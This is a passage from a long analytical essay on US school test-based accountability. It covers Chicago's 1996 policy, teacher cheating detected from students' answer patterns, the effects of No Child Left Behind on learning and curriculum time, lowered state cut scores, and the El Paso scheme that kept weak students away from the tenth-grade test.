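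In reading, students improved about equally on all types of question, but after adjusting for difficulty, they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test compared with 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob took the larger gain at the end as a sign that students were concentrating for longer. Greater effort can raise a score without any improvement in reading, although students who used to give up halfway had presumably been scoring below their real level. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and students left fewer blanks after 1996, but Jacob calculated that random guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the gains.

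Over the first year or two of the policy, scores rose by 0.23 SD in mathematics and 0.17 SD in reading, but by only 0.08 SD in science and 0.05 SD in social studies, which did not count under the policy. The lowest-scoring students fell further behind their classmates in science and social studies, which suggests that schools moved time from these subjects to reading and mathematics mainly for the students who most needed to pass. But average scores in both subjects still rose, as did scores on the state test, so Chicago looks more like the version of the 100-skill example in which teachers add effort to the tested skills than the version in which they abandon the untested ones.

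By 1998, special-education placements had risen 14 to 24%, depending on the grade. Many students in these programmes skipped the Iowa test or took it without their scores counting. Among sixth-graders in the bottom quarter nationally, placements rose about 50% in the lowest-scoring schools and not at all in the highest-scoring ones, as one would expect if fear of probation caused the increase.

Teachers also held back more children in grades where the policy did not require it. In 1997 the share of children held back was a third higher than before in first grade, twice as high in second grade, and two and a half to three times as high in fourth, fifth and seventh grades, where it had been little more than 1%. Repeating a year gave weak students more time to prepare for the high-stakes test. Some teachers may have thought repeating a year was good for the child, and Jacob found little reliable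 evidence on whether it was.

### Why an hour near the cut score is worth more

Both of Chicago's rules were based on how many students scored above a cutoff, regardless of how far above or below it they scored. A made-up class shows how this affects a teacher's incentives.

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and each student's score varies from day to day around a usual level, with a standard deviation of 5. Ana usually scores 58, Ben 40 and Carla 75. Twenty hours of extra help would raise any one student's usual score by 4 points.

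| Student | Usual score | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 58 | 34% | 66% |
| Ben | 40 | under 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Carla | 75 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the city judged the school by its average score, the 20 hours would help the school equally whether they went to Ana or Ben. If it judged the school by its pass rate, helping Ana would add about 0.31 expected passes, several hundred times as many as helping Ben. Even if Ben learned twice as fast and gained 8 points, his chance of passing would still be below 1%, so a teacher who cared only about the pass rate would help Ana.

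If the cut score were lowered to 45, help would raise Ben's chance of passing from 16% to 42%, while Ana would almost certainly pass without it. A teacher trying to raise the pass rate would then help Ben instead. So if teachers respond to these incentives, the students who gain most should change when the cut score does.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) tested this in Chicago using two reforms, one in 1996 and one in 2002, when NCLB attached stakes to the state's test. They compared students tested after each reform with students of similar prior achievement tested before it, separately for weak, middling and strong students. After both reforms, students in the middle of the distribution made noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics, but the least academically advantaged students did not. The standard students had to reach also differed between grades and years,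 and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards students near the current standard.

NCLB's eventual target of 100% should in principle have made every student matter, but the deadline was twelve years away.

Jacob's results for the 1996 reform only partly fit this. Students who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below them, but the differences between schools were considerably larger than those between students in the same school. Schools seem to have responded largely with changes that affected everyone, such as a new curriculum or more time for reading. These are harder to aim at a few students near the cut score than tutoring or small groups are.

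Fieldwork, unlike test scores, can show whether teachers chose these students deliberately. In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) studied an urban primary school in Texas and found that teachers diverted resources to the "bubble kids" they thought were close to passing the state test. Booher-Jennings called this "educational triage", after the way medical staff choose whom to treat first, and concluded that the teachers were trying to create the appearance of improvement. This was only one school, but press reports described similar instructions elsewhere. In one that Neal and Schanzenbach quote, a speaker recalled, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The speaker was also told to cross off those who would pass if tested the next day, and to concentrate on whoever was left.

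A pass rate encourages triage, but schools don't always do it. In a 2008 study of one state under NCLB, Matthew Springer found that the weakest students in schools at risk of sanctions gained more than expected, and not at the expense of the strongest. The design of the measure can also weaken the incentive. According to the Bush Center, Texas now gives schools credit for students' growth from year to year as an alternative to their level of achievement. But the state still uses a cut score, since The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that an F means at least 65% of a school's children tested below grade level.

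### Finding cheats from their students' answers

Some Chicago teachers raised their students' scores by cheating. The Iowa test papers reached schools a week or two before the test, and afterwards staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt tried to estimate how often teachers cheated. They had no access to the answer sheets and could not look for erasures, so they analysed the recorded answers of students in third to seventh grade between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes.

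They looked first for large gains that disappeared. If a teacher changes a class's answers in May, its scores jump, but the students know no more than they did, so a year later they should show a small gain or even a decline. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its average gain that year, ranked the same students' gain in the following year, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

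A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next would score 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a talented teacher produced the same initial gain and the students made average progress the next year, the class would score only 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

They then looked for suspicious answers. From students' backgrounds and their past and future scores, they estimated how likely each student was to choose each option on each question. This let them find the block of identical consecutive answers in a class that was least likely to have arisen by chance. Fifteen weak students who all get the last five, hardest questions right are much more suspicious than ten bright ones who all get the first five right. Three other measures picked up less crude methods:

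- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- answers that were very similar on some questions but not on others
- students who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Either sign could have an innocent explanation. A class might have a bad year after a good one, or give similar answers because its teacher spent months on fractions. In honest classes, though, the two signs should be nearly unrelated, and across most of the data they were only weakly related. But the share of classes with large, short-lived gains rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt projected the weak relationship from the middle of the data onto these classes and counted the excess as cheating. This let them estimate the total amount of cheating without deciding whether any particular teacher was guilty.

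They estimated that staff cheated on at least one of the four parts of the test in 3.4 to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on the threshold for a suspicious result. They describe 4 to 5% as a minimum, because their method misses much of the cheating. When they altered real data to imitate a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, they detected the cheating only 4% of the time. With six answers for half the class, they detected it somewhat more than half the time. When they simulated a good teacher who produced equally large gains legitimately, the method wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

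Cheating was more common where teachers had more to gain from it. In a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the two parts of the 1996 policy raised the chance of cheating on a given part of the test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1%. Cheating did not rise significantly in high-scoring classes, where the policy posed little threat. It was also about 50% more common where teachers tested their own students, and much rarer in mixed-grade classes, where a cheating teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

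Cheating teachers were less likely to alter the answer sheets of students whose scores did not count. They cheated most often for students between the 25th and 50th percentiles, just below the national norm that the city used to decide on probation. The cut score thus influenced whose answers teachers changed as well as whom they taught. But Jacob concluded that increased cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the city's gains after 1996.

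### The 2002 retest

The estimates still depended on assumptions about how honest classes behave. In spring 2002, Arne Duncan, then head of Chicago's schools, gave the researchers a chance to check them. Jacob and Levitt chose about 120 classrooms for the city to retest three to four weeks after the official exam (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test and closely guarded the answer sheets. The following year's scores were not yet available, so the researchers had to choose the classes using only current gains and answer patterns.

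The table shows average gains since spring 2001, in the test's own points. The figures for randomly chosen classes combine the two subjects.

| Type of class | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
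| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Randomly chosen | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Luck can't explain the drop in the first group. Classes chosen for exceptional results will probably do a little worse the next time, because some of them were lucky, but the classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their gains. The second group had looked average on the official test, but the retest showed that its students had made only about half the usual year's progress. Jacob and Levitt had suspected that the teachers in this group were weak and had cheated to hide it.

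The groups were small (each of the first three had 16 to 39 classes per subject), and a group average can't prove that a particular teacher cheated. The city investigated 29 classrooms. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, later reported that the city had fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which the city had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

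A class was also more likely to show signs of cheating if other classes in its school did, so some principals or test coordinators may have been involved. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of cheating scandals, argues that large ones tend to start with school and district leaders and can't be explained by rogue teachers.

Jacob and Levitt thought that security like that used for university admission tests would prevent most tampering with answer sheets at fairly low cost. They doubted that any safeguard could stop every way of gaming the scores. They cite, for example, schools that served higher-calorie meals on test days and schools that were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during testing.

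## No Child Left Behind: what national targets did to learning and the curriculum

Jacob could compare Chicago with other Midwestern cities that had no similar policy. Researchers studying No Child Left Behind (NCLB) had no obvious comparison group, because the law covered every public school in the country from the 2002–03 school year. National score trends can't isolate the law's effect either. A recession around the time it began may have lowered scores, while new standards for teaching mathematics and a federal reading programme worth more than $750 million may have raised them.

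### Learning on a test without stakes

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) compared states instead. Thirty states had already attached consequences to schools' test results before 2002, so the law changed little for them. Officials in some of these states complained that the law "needlessly duplicates" their own systems. In the remaining states, the threat of sanctions was new. If such threats raise achievement, scores in those states should have risen further above their earlier trend after 2002 than scores in the other thirty.

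Dee and Jacob used NAEP scores to estimate two effects of the law, a jump in scores when it began and a change in their yearly growth. In fourth-grade mathematics, scores in states new to accountability jumped by 4.44 points relative to those in other states, then gained a further 0.755 points a year. By 2007, the fifth year, the total effect was 4.44 + 5 × 0.755 = 8.2 points, or 0.26 standard deviations.

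That calculation left out states that had introduced accountability just before the law, since their schools were still adjusting. Dee and Jacob preferred a version that kept every state with enough NAEP results and counted how many years each had gone without accountability since 1991. The table compares a state that had no accountability before NCLB with one that introduced it in 1997.

| NAEP test | Average effect by 2007 | Effect at the 10th percentile | Effect at the 90th percentile |
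|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 7.2 points (0.23 SD) | 9.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 3.7 points (0.10 SD) | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Grade 4 reading | 2.3 points (0.06 SD) | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |

Of the three averages, only the one for fourth-grade mathematics is clearly different from zero. It is slightly larger than the gain from smaller classes in the Tennessee experiment, and teachers can't have produced it by drilling students for the state test alone. Scores rose in all five areas of mathematics that NAEP covers, from 0.16 SD in measurement to 0.26 SD in both algebra and number.

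In reading, the margin of error runs from a slight loss to a gain of about 5 points, so the study found no clear improvement but can't rule out a useful one. The method is also poorly suited to reading because it projects a straight line from the years before the law, and fourth-grade reading scores dropped in 1994 and rose sharply in 2002, before the law took full effect. Eighth-grade reading had only two state-level tests before the law, too few for a reliable trend, and the limited data showed no effect.

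Hispanic fourth-graders gained 11.4 points in mathematics and white fourth-graders 5.8. The estimate for black students was 4.9 points when every state counted equally, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It was 14.6 points when states with more students counted for more. The law may therefore have helped black students most in states where many of them lived.

The gain at the 10th percentile is surprising given the results from Chicago, where the weakest students made no clear progress. A fourth-grader at that level scored about 186 on NAEP in mathematics, and no state had set its cut score below the equivalent of roughly 200. Schools that cared only about their pass rate would have ignored such students. Some schools evidently did, but changes that reached whole classes, such as more time for mathematics, could still have helped students far below the cut score. Dee and Jacob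 used state averages, which can't show whether individual schools neglected certain children.

The comparison would be misleading if something else had changed after 2002 mainly in one set of states. Dee and Jacob checked poverty, household income, preschool attendance and the share of students excluded from NAEP, among other things, and found no consistent pattern that would explain the gains. States with older systems also had to adjust to the new law to some extent, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

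A comparison with Catholic schools also seemed to favour NCLB, but Dee and Jacob rejected it. In early 2002, newspapers exposed widespread sexual abuse by priests, and Catholic schools lost nearly a tenth of their students over the next two years. If the families who left differed from those who stayed, average scores could have changed for reasons unrelated to teaching.

Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, applied the same comparison to budgets and found that the law also raised annual spending by about $570 per student, mostly from state and local money. Teachers' annual pay rose by about $5,000. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore have come from the extra money, and a government that copied the penalties without the spending might see a smaller gain.

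### Schools close to failing

States applied the law's formula differently, choosing, for example, how many students a subgroup needed before it counted and how much statistical leeway to give a school. The same school could be almost certain to meet its targets in one state and at serious risk of missing them in another.

In *Under Pressure*, Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2014) used these differences to compare very similar schools that faced different risks. Under greater pressure, teachers felt less secure in their jobs, and schools moved time away from whole-class lessons and towards specialist teachers in the tested subjects. The effects on students' enjoyment of learning and their achievement in reading, mathematics and science were positive or neutral. Dee and colleagues report that a 2010 version of the paper found gains of up to 0.07 SD on low-stakes reading and science tests in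 schools on the margin of meeting their targets.

Every school in this comparison was under NCLB, so the comparison can detect only the additional effect of being close to failure. If the law improved teaching everywhere, the comparison would miss it. Dee and Jacob's method can capture a nationwide effect, but it has far fewer units to compare because it uses states rather than thousands of schools. Neither study found that accountability lowered average achievement in the tested subjects.

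### Where the extra time came from

If the school day stays the same length, more time for reading and mathematics leaves less for everything else. The Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington that advocates for public education, asked officials in a nationally representative sample of school districts how they had changed the elementary timetable since 2001–02, and 349 districts answered in the winter of 2006–07. Its *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports that 62% had added time for English or mathematics, and that 44% had both added time for these subjects and cut it elsewhere.

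Districts that reduced social studies cut it by an average of 76 minutes a week, about a third of its previous time. These were 36% of all districts, so if the rest changed nothing, the average cut across all districts was about 27 minutes a week.

As a check, the table uses a federal survey in which teachers reported, every few years, how many hours they spent on each subject. *Science Instructional Time Is Declining in Elementary Schools* (Blank, 2013) gives the averages for grades 1 to 4. The last column shows the change in each average between 1999–2000 and 2007–08, and the column before it repeats the calculation above for each subject.

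| Subject | Districts reporting a change | Average change in those districts (minutes a week) | Implied average for all districts | Change in teachers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | +141 | +82 | +48 |
| Mathematics | 45% | +89 | +40 | −6 |
| Social studies | 36% | −76 | −27 | −36 |
| Science | 28% | −75 | −21 | −18 |
| Recess | 20% | −50 | −10 | not asked |
| Art and music | 16% | −57 | −9 | not asked |
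| Physical education | 9% | −40 | −4 | not asked |

The two surveys give similar results for science and social studies but not for mathematics, where district officials reported a substantial increase and teachers reported almost none. In the district figures, the time added also exceeds the time cut by about 50 minutes a week. Some districts may have lengthened the school day, or counted a lesson on reading about volcanoes as English without subtracting it from science. The comparison between the surveys is rough because they cover slightly different years and grades, and a small district counts as much as a large one in the implied averages.

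Science also began to lose time well before the law. Teachers in grades 1 to 4 reported spending 3.0 hours a week on it in 1993–94, 2.6 in 1999–2000 and 2.3 in both 2003–04 and 2007–08. The accountability systems that states introduced during the 1990s might explain some of the first drop.

Dee and colleagues used the teacher survey to separate the law's effect from the older trend, again by comparing states with and without earlier accountability. They found that NCLB did not change the total time spent on the main academic subjects but moved time from science and social studies, mainly to reading. This is better evidence than the district survey that the law narrowed the curriculum, because teachers described their normal week and were not asked to judge what NCLB had done.

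District officials know which subjects they cut from the timetable, and they can report on things the federal survey left out, such as recess. But they had to remember what schools did five years earlier, and when asked about changes since a controversial law, they may blame the law for changes that were already under way. They also know less than teachers about what happens in classrooms. The Center's estimates changed a lot between surveys. Its 2006 report, which Dee and Jacob cite, said that 71% of districts had cut at least one subject to make room for reading and mathematics. In the survey a year later, 44% had both added and cut time. A quarter of the country's districts are unlikely to have restored the lost time in a year, so the difference may be due more to the questions or the sample.

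Teachers' reports are also incomplete. Morton and Dalton's *Changes in Instructional Hours in Four Subjects by Public School Teachers* (2007) notes that the hours a class teacher reports can differ from the hours a child receives, because some children leave the room for extra lessons. The school week also grew by an hour between 1987–88 and 2003–04, and the survey did not record how schools used the extra time.

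Losses in the arts are less certain. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Time for Learning* (2012) reports that eighth-graders had music and art lessons as often in 2008 as in 1994. This is evidence against the idea that schools were dropping the arts at every level, though it doesn't contradict the district survey, which covered elementary schools.

### Did students learn less science?

Students apparently did not fall behind in science, contrary to the assumption in the 100-skill example that they lose whatever their teachers neglect. Dee and Jacob repeated their comparison with NAEP science scores and found no significant effect on fourth- or eighth-graders, whether they were strong or weak students. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about 0.1 SD. The test included practical experiments as well as questions about facts, so students probably did not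 keep up merely by memorising.

One explanation is that reading and mathematics help with science. A child who reads better learns more from a science book, and one who understands graphs can make sense of an experiment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for tasks that complement each other. Reback and colleagues' results for science also fit this explanation.

Another possibility is that the cut was too small to matter much. Eighteen minutes a week comes to about 11 hours over a 36-week school year. Blank did find that students in states with more science teaching scored higher on NAEP science in 2009, but those states may differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this how much a student loses when a school cuts an hour.

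The science result also relies on tests from 2005, only three years after the law began, and fourth grade had just one earlier test for comparison. Children who started school under NCLB and had less science every year would not have reached eighth grade by then. The result also doesn't cover history, geography or civics. The teachers reported that social studies lost more time than science, and it is harder to see how better arithmetic would make up for missing history lessons.

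### Lower cut scores

A state could also help its schools meet their targets without changing any lesson, because NCLB let it choose its own cut scores. If students in two states knew the same amount, the state with the more demanding cut score would have to declare more of its schools failures.

Federal statisticians compared states' cut scores by placing them on the NAEP scale, a method explained in *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards onto the NAEP Scales* (Schneider, 2007). If, for example, 70% of a state's fourth-graders pass the state reading test, the statisticians find the NAEP score that 70% of that state's fourth-graders reach, say 205, and treat it as equivalent to the state's cut score. A state whose cut score is equivalent to 225 has a harder standard.

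Many states set low standards for "proficient". NAEP has its own levels, including Basic, which means partial mastery, and Proficient, which is more demanding. According to Education Week (2009), 31 states had set their fourth-grade reading standard below even NAEP's Basic level, and 15 had done so for eighth-grade reading. Dee and Jacob note that only Massachusetts set its fourth-grade mathematics standard above NAEP's Proficient level. That level is deliberately ambitious, so a state could reasonably aim lower, but a parent whose child was "proficient" in one of the 31 states could easily have overestimated how well the child read.

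Standards also seemed to be falling. Between 2005 and 2007, the eighth-grade mathematics standard dropped in 16 states and rose in four, according to the federal comparison, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009). Mark Schneider, who ran the federal statistics agency until 2008, told Education Week that many states were "changing the bar" as 2014 approached.

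Mapping state cut scores onto the NAEP scale can't distinguish a lower cut score from score inflation. Suppose a state keeps the same test and cut score, but teachers get better at preparing students for that test, and the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while NAEP scores stay the same. The cut score would now match a lower point on the NAEP scale, so the state would appear to have relaxed its standard. Either way, "proficient" means less than it did, but only lowering the cut score requires a decision by state officials.

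The National Center for Education Statistics' *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2007) adds that states can look more or less strict because their tests cover different material or use different kinds of question. Dee and Jacob estimated that states new to accountability lowered their fourth-grade mathematics standards by 8 to 10 NAEP points between 2003 and 2007, while states with older systems did not lower theirs. This difference would be expected if the law's penalties had prompted the change. However, the estimate covers only about half the states and is too imprecise to rule out no change.

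### Weaker federal pressure, then falling scores

Congress did not revise the law in time for the 2014 deadline. From 2012, the Obama administration instead gave most states waivers from the law's requirements. In return, states had to adopt standards meant to prepare students for college and work, evaluate teachers partly by their students' progress, and concentrate on their weakest schools.

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 made the retreat permanent by dropping the target of universal proficiency and the fixed sequence of penalties. It kept the annual tests in reading and mathematics, separate results for each subgroup and the rule that 95% of students take part. States now set their own goals and choose how to intervene, though they must identify at least the lowest-performing 5% of the schools that receive federal money for disadvantaged students. They must also use some other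 measure of school quality, and many chose chronic absence, the share of students who miss a large part of the school year.

National scores stopped rising at about the same time. The table shows average NAEP scores from the year before the decline became visible, the last tests before the pandemic, and 2024.

| NAEP test | 2013 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 242 | 241 | 237 |
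| Grade 8 mathematics | 285 | 282 | 274 |
| Grade 4 reading | 222 | 220 | 215 |
| Grade 8 reading | 268 | 263 | 258 |

Supporters of accountability argue that schools relaxed once the penalties ended. The timing fits, and so does the pattern of losses before the pandemic, when the weakest students lost the most ground and the strongest mostly held steady. The law's subgroup targets were meant to stop schools neglecting weak students. Dee and Jacob's estimates of the law's benefits are also largest for the weakest students, although the differences between weak and strong students are within the margin of error.

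But the decline doesn't look like a reversal of NCLB's gains. The law's clearest effect was on fourth-grade mathematics, where scores had fallen by only one point by 2019. Most fourth-graders tested that year had started school in about 2014, so in most states they had never attended school under the law's original rules. Eighth-grade reading scores fell by five points, although researchers had found no sign that the law had improved them.

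Schools may have kept the textbooks, specialist teachers and habits they acquired under NCLB, which would delay any loss. Dee and Jacob's data also end in 2007, so their study would have missed any later benefits in reading. Even so, blaming the end of the penalties for most of the decline in reading requires extra assumptions.

Several other explanations fit at least part of the pattern. Smartphones became common among teenagers in the same years, and if they distract older children more, that would help explain why eighth-graders lost more than fourth-graders. States had cut school budgets after the 2008 recession, and most had introduced new curriculum standards. Average reading scores were also declining across the richer countries that take the international PISA tests, most of which never had anything like NCLB. American adults did worse in an international survey of literacy and numeracy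 in 2023 than in 2017, and most of them had left school before the waivers. This suggests a cause outside schools, though it doesn't show how much of the children's decline that cause explains. School closures and absences during the pandemic make the effect of accountability even harder to isolate from 2020 onwards.

A better test would compare states that relaxed accountability with states that kept it strict, as Dee and Jacob compared states that introduced it at different times. This is difficult because most states received their waivers within a couple of years of each other, and a state that relaxed its rules may also have changed its standards and tests.

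Reardon, Ho and Min found that state test trends were more favourable than NAEP trends by an average of 0.05 SD every two years. At that rate, the gap would have grown to 0.15 SD between 2013 and 2019, about the size of the fall in eighth-grade reading on NAEP. A state with an average gap that kept the same test throughout would therefore have shown parents and officials almost no decline. The gap was smaller than in earlier studies, which is consistent with weaker pressure producing less inflation, but those studies covered different states and tests.

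As of late 2026, the 2015 law still requires states to test students in reading and mathematics every year from grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. The Trump administration has loosened federal control around those tests. By 2 December it had given a record 30 states the power to waive some conditions on federal funding for their school districts (Klein, 2026, *Ed. Dept. Has Now Granted 30 States Some Federal Funding Flexibility*).

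Some states have received broader waivers. In June, Indiana became the third state allowed to merge some of its federal education funds, and its waiver also changed how much academic results count in its high school ratings, according to *Indiana wins federal OK to merge education funds* (Beck, 2026). Ohio won approval for a waiver on 30 October.

The education department also suspended its comprehensive reviews of how states carry out the law, Klein (2026) reports in *Ed. Dept. Isn't Ensuring States Get Reliable Chronic Absence Data, Watchdog Says*. Congress's investigators found that the suspension was one reason the department was not closely monitoring how states track chronic absence, a measure many states had added to rely less on test scores.

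## El Paso and Texas: weak students kept out of the test count

A school can raise its pass rate without improving its teaching by changing who takes the test. No Child Left Behind (NCLB) made this harder by requiring 95% participation, but high schools had to test only one grade, and Texas chose the tenth. The state calculated participation by dividing the number of students who took the test by the number enrolled in tenth grade on test day. Neither number included students whom the school still classified as ninth-graders.

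### How El Paso shrank its tenth grade

Lorenzo García became superintendent of the El Paso Independent School District, on the Mexican border, in 2006. His contract offered bonuses of up to $18,000 a year if the district met goals that included state and federal test targets. Bowie, the high school in the most trouble, missed its federal targets six years in a row and had reached the law's last stage of sanctions by 2008–09.

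García later admitted that he had set out to keep weak students away from the tenth-grade test. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's 2013 audit, *El Paso Independent School District's Compliance With the Accountability and Academic Assessment*, describes how. On 12 August 2008 an associate superintendent emailed Bowie to put every student arriving from a foreign school in ninth grade for a year, whatever credits the student had earned. Bowie's former principal understood this to mean students from Mexico. Eight days later, high schools received a second email with instructions to keep students who were repeating ninth grade in that grade until May, even if they earned enough credits in the autumn to move up. Those with enough credits would otherwise have become tenth-graders in January and taken the test in the spring.

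Staff also changed passing grades to failing ones. Under NCLB, high schools were also judged on graduation rates, so the district then ran catch-up courses to help the students it had held back graduate on time. According to the Texas Observer's *Faking the Grade* (2012), some of these courses gave full credit for a single two-hour weekend class or a research paper.

The district had bought software that used practice tests to predict who would pass. Its official purpose was to find students who needed help, but Type Investigations' *Children Left Behind* (2013) reports that García had staff use it to choose students to push out.

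The effect is visible in Bowie's enrolment.

| Autumn | Ninth-graders | Tenth-graders a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 442 | 340 | −23% |
| 2004 | 472 | 369 | −22% |
| 2005 | 399 | 347 | −13% |
| 2006 | 383 | 303 | −21% |
| 2007 | 381 | 170 | −55% |
| 2008 | 388 | 212 | −45% |

Of Bowie's 381 ninth-graders in 2007, 303 were in ninth grade for the first time. The federal auditors checked the first 200 of these alphabetically and found that 84 never took the tenth-grade test in the next three years. Fifty had withdrawn from school. Another 29 had skipped tenth grade, 8 of them after one year in ninth grade and 21 after two. Bowie moved four others between grades just before or after the test and kept the last one in ninth grade.

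At Coronado, a high school in a richer part of the city, 44 of the 200 students sampled missed the test. The school was not facing sanctions. Nearly all of the 44 had withdrawn, and only three had skipped tenth grade. Neither school's sample was random, so the auditors did not extend the figures to the whole school. But 27 of the 32 students who skipped tenth grade at the two schools had earned enough credits for tenth grade by the start of the spring 2009 semester, which is hard to explain as ordinary academic failure.

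### What leaving them out does to the numbers

Suppose a school has 300 tenth-graders. Each of the 180 stronger students has an 80% chance of passing, and each of the 120 weaker ones has a 20% chance. The school can expect 144 + 24 = 168 passes, or 56%. If it keeps 90 of the weaker students in ninth grade, it can expect 144 + 6 = 150 passes out of 210, or 71%. If the stronger students average 70 marks and the weaker ones 50, the school's average score also rises, from 62 to 67, even though no student has learned any more.

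If a school's overall pass rate is *p* and it removes a share *s* of its students, whose pass rate is *q*, the overall rate rises by *s*(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *s*). Here the rise is 0.3 × (0.56 − 0.20)/0.7, or about 15 percentage points.

The 95% rule would have worked well if the same 90 students had stayed in tenth grade and missed the test. Participation would have been 70%, and the school would have missed its target. It could have left out only 15 of them without breaking the rule, which would have raised its pass rate to 58%. By moving the 90 to another grade, the school raises its pass rate by the full 15 points and reports 100% participation.

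Bowie met its federal targets in 2009 and 2010. In July 2010 the district again allowed ninth-graders to move up in the middle of the year. Bowie missed its reading target in 2011 and its reading and mathematics targets in 2012. Some of the earlier improvement may have been real, because Bowie had hired a new principal and 13 new reading and mathematics teachers as part of its restructuring. The later failures may partly reflect rising targets. The auditors concluded only that nobody could rely on the results for 2009 to 2011.

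### Why it took so long to come out

In 2009 Dan Wever, a former school board member, noticed the missing tenth-graders while looking through public enrolment figures to find out how Bowie had improved so quickly. He took the figures to Eliot Shapleigh, a state senator who had been hearing from parents whose children the school had turned away. That October a Bowie counsellor also complained to the district about suspicious changes to 77 students' records.

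The Texas Education Agency investigated in 2010 and cleared the district twice. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on the Texas Education Agency's Investigation* (2013) found that the agency had assigned one investigator, who relied mainly on information from the district, did not go to El Paso and interviewed nobody there. The investigator also ruled that five of the ten allegations were outside the agency's authority, including the claims that schools had held students back or moved them past tenth grade to avoid the test. The district's own auditor, whose report went to García, confirmed in 2011 that staff had moved 24 students from ninth to eleventh grade without enough credits, but found nothing that tended to prove an attempt to manipulate the ratings.

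El Paso's success made the state look good too, so the state agency was not the disinterested evaluator that Campbell had recommended. It also depended on the district for evidence, which employees had good reason not to volunteer. Mark Mendoza, the district's director of student services, told KERA News' *El Paso Schools Cheating Scandal* (2013) that anyone who said no to García "was gone".

The FBI arrested García in August 2011 over a $450,000 contract he had steered to an acquaintance without competitive bidding. He pleaded guilty to fraud in June 2012 and also admitted the testing scheme. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, fined him $56,500, the amount of his bonuses, and ordered him to pay $180,000 in restitution. The state replaced the elected school board with appointed managers.

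Prosecutors had less success with his subordinates. Myrna Gamboa, an administrator who pleaded guilty to conspiring with García, received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to KVIA's *Former EPISD Administrator Learns Punishment for Role in Cheating Scandal*. Damon Murphy, a former associate superintendent, pleaded guilty in January 2017 and admitted giving principals "marching orders" to stop weak students from reaching tenth grade (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Texas' *Former E.P.I.S.D. Associate Superintendent Pleads Guilty To Fraud Scheme*). But the trial of five other administrators ended early that June because prosecutors had not handed over documents to the defence. In 2019 the government let Murphy and two others withdraw their guilty pleas, and agreed to drop the charges against them and two remaining defendants if they met certain conditions. The U.S.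 Attorney's Office, Western District of Texas' *Statement by U.S. Attorney John F. Bash Re* (2019) adds that all five accepted responsibility or admitted the conduct.

### The students who left

The judge who sentenced García suggested that the scheme had affected more than 250 students. Shapleigh thought the number could be in the thousands. A firm count would require going through students' files one by one, and the files are unreliable. Of the 50 students in the Bowie sample who withdrew, the school recorded 32 as having returned to their home country. Type Investigations interviewed a young woman who had never left El Paso, although her withdrawal form listed a move abroad as the reason, which kept her out of the school's dropout figures. She said staff had told her to say she had gone to Juárez, the Mexican city across the river.

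One student tried three times to re-enrol, and the school refused each time. Another had good grades but had test anxiety and kept failing the state test, the measure that counted for the school. When she was 18, administrators told her she was too old and had to leave, though Texas law gave her the right to stay until 21.

From August 2012, a team of 11 district employees looked for former students and encouraged them to come back. Chammah (2012), in *As Fallout From Scandal Continues, El Paso ISD Looks to Aid Dropouts*, reports that the team was visiting 60 a day by December. Many of the students had moved, and others had jobs or children and could not attend long classes on weekdays. By October 2013 the district had found only 19 who were able and willing to return.

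### Exemptions, repeated grades and suspensions elsewhere

El Paso was an extreme case, and researchers have looked for milder versions of the same behaviour in ordinary school records. In the 1990s Texas schools could exempt some students from the state test, for example because of a disability. The state rated schools partly on the separate pass rates of white, black, Hispanic and poor students, so one weak group could hold down a whole school's rating. Exempting a weak Hispanic student was most useful to a school when the Hispanic pass rate was keeping it from a better rating.

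To separate strategy from honest classification, Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, worked out which groups of students each school could exempt to help its rating, then checked whether exemption rates had changed most for those groups. They compared groups within the same school, as well as different schools and periods with different rules. On this comparison, a school would look suspicious if it exempted more students only from the group holding its rating down, but not if it exempted many students from every group. They found "a moderate degree of strategic behavior". They also noted that a state can't simply ban exemptions, because some students have disabilities or language difficulties that make the test a poor measure of what they know.

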